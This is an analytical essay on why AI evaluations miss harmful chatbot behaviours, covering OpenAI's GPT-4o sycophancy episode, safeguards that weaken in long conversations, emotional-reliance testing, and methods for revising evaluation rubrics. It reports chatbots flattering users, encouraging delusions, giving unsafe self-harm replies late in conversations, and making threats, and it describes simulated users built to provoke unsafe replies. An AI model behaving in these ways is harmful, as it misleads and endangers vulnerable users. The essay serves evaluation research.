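An evaluation can miss a behaviour because nobody imagined it, because somebody imagined it but nobody measured it, or because somebody noticed it but a manager overruled them. Only the first is strictly a failure of foresight. Adding a criterion can fix the second, but the third also requires changing how the company decides what to release.

OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o was mostly of the second and third kinds. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Anyone writing a rubric from those rules could have included it. The episode suggests that a company can know about a risk without testing for it. It is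 poor evidence for the criteria drift argument that people can't know their criteria before seeing outputs.

Even a sycophancy test might not have prevented the release. OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. The A/B test results could have outweighed a poor sycophancy score, as they did other signals.

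Sycophancy was foreseen only if the term covers both praising bad business plans and encouraging delusions. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, described this as behaviour "we hadn't seen before". ChatGPT also told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. A developer who expected a chatbot to praise bad business plans might not have expected these responses, and a test made up of business plans might have missed them.

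### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safety rules. That month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against the company.

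In 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and the new chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that this happened in extended conversations and led to a debate inside OpenAI about models that might manipulate people. So OpenAI already knew that a chatbot could misbehave in long conversations, but it is less clear that anyone had connected this with advice about suicide. OpenAI says only that it "learned over time" that the safeguards weakened, so it may not have thought to test for this problem, or its tests may have missed it.

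In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described a new set of long test conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable. That month, Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made meaningful improvements.

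By May 2026, OpenAI was testing chatbots with simulated users who tried to provoke unsafe replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that these conversations change in response to the chatbot, and that the score counts every reply. OpenAI's standard tests score only the last reply, so they would miss dangerous advice given earlier in a conversation that ended with a sensible answer.

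The same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. They address cases where a user reveals suicidal thoughts in one conversation on Monday and asks an apparently harmless question in another on Thursday. Even a very long test conversation would miss this problem. OpenAI also reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is difficult to interpret without the starting score, since a rise from 10% to 15% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

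OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, shows a partial reversal of this progress. It compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that ChatGPT had used since June. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies to simulated users fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop that meant the share breaking the rules tripled. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. The new model still did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9%.

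OpenAI released the update, noting that undesirable responses had not increased when it tried the model on real users. As in April 2025, favourable user data outweighed a warning. However, this test measured whether the model gave users harmful replies, which is much more relevant than whether users liked it, the measure used in the earlier A/B test. OpenAI also published the poor score.

Even so, finding no increase may mean little when harmful replies are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a chatbot replies badly to 1 in 100 of these, or 5 per million messages overall. If a new version tripled that rate, a trial with a million messages per version would find, on average, 5 bad replies from the old version and 15 from the new one, a difference only just statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and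 GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) similarly cautions that its own A/B tests were relatively small and that the results have "wide error bars".

### Emotional reliance as a later-added test

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as when a user neglects relationships or obligations for it. Its employees were debating this in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, because Replika, an app for creating AI friends, used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was risky and later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

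OpenAI began to study users' reliance on ChatGPT in 2024 with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who had agreed to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it gave OpenAI a good reason to test for reliance before releasing new models. OpenAI didn't add reliance to its standard tests until October 2025, although it had known about the risk for five years.

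OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the new test to older models. The 15 August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance, and the 3 October version scored 0.976. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models did badly, which partly explains the older version's low score. A different model might have scored higher simply by failing on different cases. The scores may therefore exaggerate both the fault that earlier checks missed and OpenAI's later improvement. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. Their result supports a real improvement but doesn't establish its exact size.

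Scores from different documents aren't comparable either. The August version scored 0.507 in the October document and 0.688 in the November one. The table therefore compares each new model with its predecessor using scores from the same document.

| New model | Predecessor's score for emotional reliance | New model's score | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.986 | 0.945 | Fixed conversations |
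| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 0.995 | 0.963 | Simulated users |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.989 | 0.961 | Simulated users |

All three new models scored lower than their predecessors, and OpenAI released all three. It described the first drop as slight, the second as not statistically significant and the third score as largely comparable. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant together, the two later models both scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, so there was no steady decline. Adding a criterion made the drops visible, but it didn't determine how large a drop should stop a release.

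The test may also miss much of what matters. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's measures for mental health, reliance and self-harm only check whether the model violated its policy. A chatbot could follow the policy in every reply and still leave someone wanting to talk to it instead of their friends. The 2024 study could detect such an outcome because researchers followed people for a month and asked how they were.

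### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking launches over behaviour problems, even those it could not measure precisely. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try models early, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

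OpenAI has visibly kept some of these promises. It reports in the GPT-5.1 document that it measured undesired responses during A/B tests, and it published a system card for the August 2026 update that included the unfavourable scores. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to test models on more ordinary conversations, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and the results are labelled automatically. OpenAI used this method to forecast that the rate of disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The method does not rely on scenarios devised by an evaluation designer, but the labels still come from a list, and it has the usual limits of static evaluation.

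The promise about sycophancy is harder to check. OpenAI claimed significant advances in minimising it in the GPT-5 system card. But the system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 update have no section on sycophancy, though they have sections on hallucination, mental health and self-harm. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy internally, but readers of those cards can't compare the scores or tell whether a tester's unease could now stop a release when every score looks good.

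Commercial pressure to please users hasn't gone away. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o remained available to paying customers until February 2026. OpenAI said it retired the model because use was declining, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found its harmful effects difficult to contain. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might show what the testers reported in April 2025.

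### Did testing ever catch such a behaviour first?

We know about these three cases because something went wrong. If testers notice a strange behaviour and developers fix it before release, there may be no published account. We therefore can't use the three cases to estimate how often testing fails. Testing could have caught 97 faults out of 100 and missed only these three, or it could have caught none.

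The closest documented success came in the testing of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which OpenAI presented in May 2024. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often, and at the end of the testing some told it, "I'll miss you." OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so the testers probably had no criterion for it. Their own behaviour revealed the attachment and led to the study with MIT.

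The testers' discovery was only a partial success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that it changed or delayed voice mode, and OpenAI's employees already knew of the general risk, having discussed attachment since 2020. The study also found that voice mode made no difference, so although the testers' reaction pointed to a real problem, it suggested the wrong cause.

The GPT-4o update is arguably a better example of human testing working. People who talked freely to the model noticed a fault that the formal evaluations had missed, and they warned about it before the release. We don't know how often the same people felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. The 30% in the earlier calculation was invented, and a much higher figure would make OpenAI's decision look more reasonable. A company could measure the real figure by recording its testers' doubts before every release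 and checking some months later which ones were justified.

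## How rubrics are revised to catch new behaviour

A doubt like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o can become a criterion only if somebody writes it down and works out what caused it. The simplest way to collect such doubts is a comment box where raters note anything that bothered them, alongside their usual scores. Somebody then groups the comments that describe the same fault and drafts a criterion for any fault that is common or serious enough. With a comment box, several of the financial advisers in the pension example might have written that Chatbot A flattered the user, and the next rubric could have taken points off for flattery.

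Revising a rubric to catch new behaviour depends on experts being able to say what is wrong. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) describes a voice assistant helping someone who is cooking in a hurry. Experts preferred a one-sentence reply to a detailed one, but none of them stated the rule behind that preference, which is that extra detail is a fault when the user has no time. They had been asked for scores. They might have explained their preference in a comment box, but the person sorting the comments can misread them. For example, some of OpenAI's testers complained about GPT-4o's tone, and a reader who wasn't thinking about flattery could easily have classed that as a complaint about style.

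### Field tests with ordinary users

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, used experts and ordinary users in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). The pilot gave chatbots three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary needs, and planning a trip. Some tests used fixed prompts. In others, red teamers tried to make the chatbot break its rules, or field testers used it as they might at home, for as long as they liked. Seven annotators labelled 508 of the dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

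Ordinary users can reveal problems that a rubric doesn't cover. NIST scores risk from 0 to 10, with higher numbers being worse. Field testers' answers gave one television chatbot a perfect 0 for revealing spoilers, but 5 for being unhelpful and 5 for being incomplete, which a rubric covering only spoilers would have missed.

Field tests also miss things that fixed prompts catch. A meal-planning chatbot scored 2.80 in field testing and 6.30 on fixed prompts, which mentioned a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". Perhaps few field testers had such needs. Ordinary users can't report a fault they don't recognise, such as a wrong train time they haven't yet relied on. A single session also can't show whether a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months.

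The red teamers' questionnaire included a question about whether the chatbot had produced anything harmful outside the assigned scenario, and what it was. This is a good way to find faults that no criterion covers. But the published example scores use only two items from that questionnaire, the number of successful attacks and the relevance of the replies, so a report of unexpected harm would not have changed them. The field testers' questionnaire didn't include the question.

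NIST's method of combining answers can also hide a warning. In its examples, the field testers' overall score equals the median of five questionnaire items. If one item scored 10 and the other four scored 0, the median would be 0, so someone has to read the individual answers as well as the overall score.

### Simulated users in many situations

A field test may include nobody with mania or psychosis, and recruiting people in crisis to see whether a chatbot makes them worse would be unethical. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated such users instead. Their system, SIM-VAIL, pairs each of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan, to create 30 user profiles.

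Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. It was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It ended each conversation when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. An LLM judge then scored the chatbot's behaviour on 39 dimensions, 13 of them about mental health.

Combining users' vulnerabilities with their intentions revealed problems that would have been missed with a shorter list of users. The chatbots generally behaved best with users who had OCD, but did worse when those users sought to depend on the chatbot or asked for help with a risky action. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour, such as validating a user's feelings, reinforced that user's particular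 problem, so a rubric that always rewards validation would have given those replies extra points.

To check the judge, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. A clinician's rating correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with another clinician's. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician, but both correlations are modest. The judge distinguished conversations chosen for their clearly high or clearly low risk with an AUC of 0.98, so it seems dependable in obvious cases but much less so in ordinary ones.

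SIM-VAIL covers many more situations than a few handwritten scenarios, but it still works from lists. It never includes a user who fits none of its 30 profiles, and it has no separate score for a harm outside its 39 dimensions. The clinicians checked whether the judge had scored listed behaviours correctly, so their review couldn't show whether the list was complete.

### GrowLoop's revision loop

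Comments, field tests and simulations can show that a rubric needs to change, but people still have to rewrite it. Language models instead do most of the rewriting in GrowLoop, which Lin and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Alibaba to judge how human-like a chatbot's conversation is.

The process starts with three experts rating replies as 0 (fatal), 1 (poor) or 2 (good). The researchers selected 50 conversations, each with replies from four models, for which the experts had agreed on every reply. Language models analysed these 200 "seed" replies to identify why the experts had preferred some to others, using published rubrics as a guide to structure. They then drafted a safety rubric for fatal faults, such as made-up facts, and a quality rubric for everything else. A reply with a fatal fault scores 0 however good it is otherwise.

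GrowLoop revises each rubric separately:

1. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scores the seed replies using the current rubric.
2. The system lists every reply on which the judge and the experts disagree.
3. A language model looks for a weakness in the rubric that explains several of these disagreements.
4. It rewrites the definition or scale responsible, and deletes something else to stop the rubric from growing.
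5. It sets aside the reply that prompted the change, and keeps the change only if it also resolves other disagreements of the same kind.

The loop repeats until the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of replies for safety or 85% for quality.

In one seed conversation, the user kept telling the chatbot to leave them alone, and it promised to stop talking and quietly keep them company. The experts gave this reply a 1, but the judge gave it a 2. The criterion for length was based on whether the content was relevant to the topic. After it was revised to depend on whether the user had requested the content, the judge's score matched the experts'. The revision also corrected the judge's score in a similar conversation that the researchers had written as a check.

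After six iterations, the safety rubric reached 91.5% agreement with the experts (183 of the 200 replies). The experts had found fatal faults in 67 replies, so a judge that never found one would have agreed with them 66.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues also report 95.3% agreement on safety for the same judge, but no whole number of replies out of 200 gives that percentage, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. Agreement on the quality rubric rose from 65.4% to 86.6% in ten iterations.

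These figures all come from the replies used to revise the rubrics, so they probably overstate how well the rubrics work on new ones. For a fairer test, the experts rated 712 replies to 178 new conversations, but agreed unanimously on only 51% of the replies. Lin and colleagues formed 355 pairs from the unanimously rated replies and tested whether each method could identify the better reply or recognise a tie. GrowLoop was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the next-best methods. On a measure that left out true ties and gave half credit for wrongly predicting one, GrowLoop scored 87% and its closest competitor 85%, so most of its advantage came from handling ties.

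GrowLoop had used the rubric to help generate the test's 178 conversations, so they are more likely to test for faults that the rubric already covers. Lin and colleagues also drew on real conversations and experts' suggestions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

GrowLoop's design includes a way to find new faults. When a problem keeps recurring and no criterion explains it, experts rate examples, which the system adds to the seed before running the loop again. The published experiments did not test this step. They show that language models can fit a rubric to experts' existing ratings, but not how well the system would discover a new fault such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

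### Growing a rubric for emotional support

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) revised a rubric without using human ratings as the target. They tested 49 models in short emotional support conversations, with GPT-5.5 playing the user and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge.

People wrote the first nine criteria, which the paper calls dimensions. To reduce overlap, if scores on two dimensions had a correlation above 0.85, the system dropped the one that separated the models less. This left seven dimensions.

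In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed three changes at a time, such as adding a dimension or a test scenario. The system kept the best of them if it raised this product:

$$F = \text{discrimination} \times \text{reliability} \times \text{transfer} \times \text{orthogonality}$$

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination measures how widely the scores separate different models, and transfer measures the same thing on a type of conversation held back from the process. Reliability measures how consistently the judge repeats its scores, and orthogonality measures how little the dimensions overlap. Because the factors are multiplied, a dimension that overlaps little with the others still can't succeed if the judge scores it at random. The system added four dimensions, including one on the pace of the conversation and one on the user's sense of agency, and stopped after four rounds without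 improvement.

The final rubric therefore has 11 dimensions, but the main results don't use all of them. The paper uses four versions:

| Dimensions | How the version came about | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | People wrote them | The judge scored all nine, and the models' overall averages use them |
| 8 | The nine without one that judges read in opposite ways | Main comparisons between judges |
| 7 | The nine without the two that overlapped | The official rubric for the test of 49 models |
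| 11 | The seven plus four that a language model wrote | Checking the findings afterwards |

The eight-dimension version left out the dimension that measured whether a chatbot contradicted itself. On this dimension, Claude scored 222 conversations at 8 or more out of 10, meaning few contradictions. GPT-5.4 scored 218 of them below 3, apparently because it treated a high score as meaning many contradictions. The selection process had kept this dimension among the seven. Its rules checked for overlap and for consistency between one judge's repeated scores, so they could not detect that another judge had reversed the scale.

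The paper's main finding came from "advice restraint", a human-written dimension that measures whether a chatbot avoids giving unwanted advice. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, its score fell by 2.44 points, while the average of all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. This strongly supports reporting each dimension's score separately. It is weaker support for automatic revision, which proposed deleting advice restraint in six rounds, though the formula rejected the deletion each time.

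The formula also makes the procedure least likely to add a criterion for a fault that every model shares. Discrimination is an average across dimensions, so a new dimension on which every model scores the same lowers the average. If all chatbots flattered users equally, for example, the procedure would be unlikely to add a dimension for flattery.

### Testing the rubric without human ratings

Huang and colleagues argue that people agree too little about emotional support to provide a reliable standard. In place of a human reference group, they offer three tests, which they call certificates. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted full reporting of results as a fourth, but they now treat it as good practice.

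The first test is whether LLM judges from different companies agree on how the models rank. The second is whether the findings hold when other judges do the scoring. The third uses judges up to 17 months older than the main one, to check that agreement depends on a judge's capability, not on when it was trained. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the first two tests are not fully independent, because they use the same five judges.

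A rubric could pass all three tests and still measure the wrong thing, because the judges may share a mistaken idea of good support. On 74 real conversations between people, the main judge's scores correlated with those of three other judges at 0.75 to 0.85. The judges' scores correlated with participants' ratings at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better. Huang and colleagues say their tests can't replace a study in which people use the same rubric, and they have not run one.

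Huang and colleagues also recorded 11 forecasts about models they had not yet tested, and they promise to report every result. Forecasts can be a good test, since nobody can adjust a rubric to fit results that don't exist yet. But outsiders can't confirm when the team made these, because it kept the dated records itself. The team says a wrong forecast would count against its explanation of the models' behaviour but would support its method, by showing that it can be proved wrong. If the method gains support whether a forecast is right or wrong, the forecasts can't test it.

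### Human-written and model-written criteria

Both GrowLoop and the emotional support rubric rely on language models to write criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies for which people's preferences were already known. Expert annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each pair after seeing the user's request but not the replies.

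In one experiment, two people used these human-written criteria to choose the better reply in 100 of the pairs, and were right 92.0% of the time. With criteria written by Google's Gemini, they were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini was less accurate than they were with either set, scoring 83.0% with the human-written criteria and 54.0% with its own. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 61.0% is about ten points, so the 31-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

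One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the chatbot to ask for the rate. The model-written ones checked the arithmetic, so even a rater who applied them perfectly would have chosen the worse reply, which made up a rate of 3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of generating criteria recovered only 26% to 54% of the human-written ones. The researchers call model-written criteria that match no human-written one "hallucinations", which seems too harsh. Sadler observed of essays that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool, so a criterion missing from the human list may still be valid.

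Having models refine their own criteria didn't close the gap. Over successive rounds, accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. GrowLoop probably improved because its models had experts' ratings to learn from, while the models in this test had only the user's request. If so, a team that wants to improve a rubric should pay for new human judgements before more rounds of automatic revision.

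The same results are evidence in favour of preset rubrics. The annotators hadn't seen the replies when they wrote their criteria, yet the criteria usually identified the better reply. This is compatible with the evidence on criteria drift, because an incomplete rubric can still identify the better of two replies. The pairs were deliberately difficult. The worse reply was often longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary replies.

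### Does higher agreement mean a better rubric?

Agreement can rise after a revision because the rubric better reflects what experts care about, or only because it is easier to apply. Suppose raters agree 94% of the time on each of nine criteria, and 60% of the time on a tenth, "Does not encourage a rash decision". Average agreement is 90.6%. Deleting the tenth criterion raises the average to 94%, but the rubric then misses Chatbot A's main fault, which is encouraging rash decisions.

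Agreement can also rise because a revision makes the judge repeat the experts' mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe a reply that gave a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. All three experts scored it acceptable or good, while the LLM judge flagged that the chatbot had overstepped its role. GrowLoop would not have used this reply for revision because the experts' scores weren't unanimous. But if all three had given it a 2 and it had been in the seed, the loop would have counted the judge's flag as an error. Revising the rubric to remove that flag would have raised agreement but made the rubric worse.

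Some tests of a rubric don't depend on agreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a rubric led raters to the reply that people had preferred. Huang and colleagues also scored artificial models designed to behave in known ways, and the scores matched 13 of 16 predictions. For a chatbot that gives advice, a team could ask people who didn't help write the rubric to plant faults in some conversations, then compare how many faults raters find using the old and new versions. If agreement rises but raters find no more faults, the revision has only made their ratings more consistent. This test covers only faults that somebody has already imagined.

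### Comparing scores before and after a revision

A revised rubric produces scores on a new scale. Suppose that in June the financial advisers add a 5-point criterion, "Questions a risky plan before encouraging it", to their 20-point rubric. They tested one version of a chatbot in March and now test an updated version. The table gives each version's average points and share of the maximum.

| Chatbot | Old rubric, 20 points | New rubric, 25 points |
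|---|---|---|
| March version | 16.0 (0.80) | 17.0 (0.68) |
| June version | 16.5 (0.825) | 19.0 (0.76) |

If the advisers publish 0.80 in March and 0.76 in June, the chatbot appears to have got worse. Rescoring the March conversations with the new rubric shows that it improved from 0.68 to 0.76. The apparent change has two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.76-0.80}_{\text{apparent change}} = \underbrace{(0.76-0.68)}_{\text{chatbot}} + \underbrace{(0.68-0.80)}_{\text{rubric}}$$

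The chatbot gained 0.08, and the change of rubric took away 0.12.

The advisers can save money by rescoring only a sample of the March conversations. If the difference between a conversation's old and new scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, they can estimate the new rubric's average effect to within about 0.04 from 50 conversations, or to within about 0.02 from 200. At the earlier figure of $100 per conversation for three clinicians, those samples would cost $5,000 and $20,000.

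The advisers can't apply the 0.12 correction to other chatbots. Suppose a competitor's chatbot also scored 0.80 in March but always questioned risky plans. Under the new rubric it would score 21 out of 25, or 0.84, but subtracting 0.12 would give 0.68. The advisers therefore need to rescore some conversations from every chatbot they want to compare.

Changing the simulated user or the judge, like changing the rubric, makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 out of 10, but Anthropic's own models had played the user and judged the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They concluded that favouritism didn't explain the result because 1.9 was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from the original test. A fair comparison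 would also have retested the other chatbots with GPT-5, since their scores might have changed too.

Huang and colleagues rescored the original GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 conversations with the 11-dimension rubric and found that advice restraint fell by 2.53 points, close to the original 2.44. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the revision had added dimensions without changing the wording of that one. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of conversations to compare versions of a rubric, but leave this for future work.

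Rescoring works only if the old conversations gave the new fault a chance to appear. If no user in March had proposed a risky plan, the advisers would have to run the March version again on new scenarios. If the developer had withdrawn that version by then, they could not find out how it would have scored on the new criterion. When Huang and colleagues tried to use older Claude models as judges in May 2026, five were no longer available.
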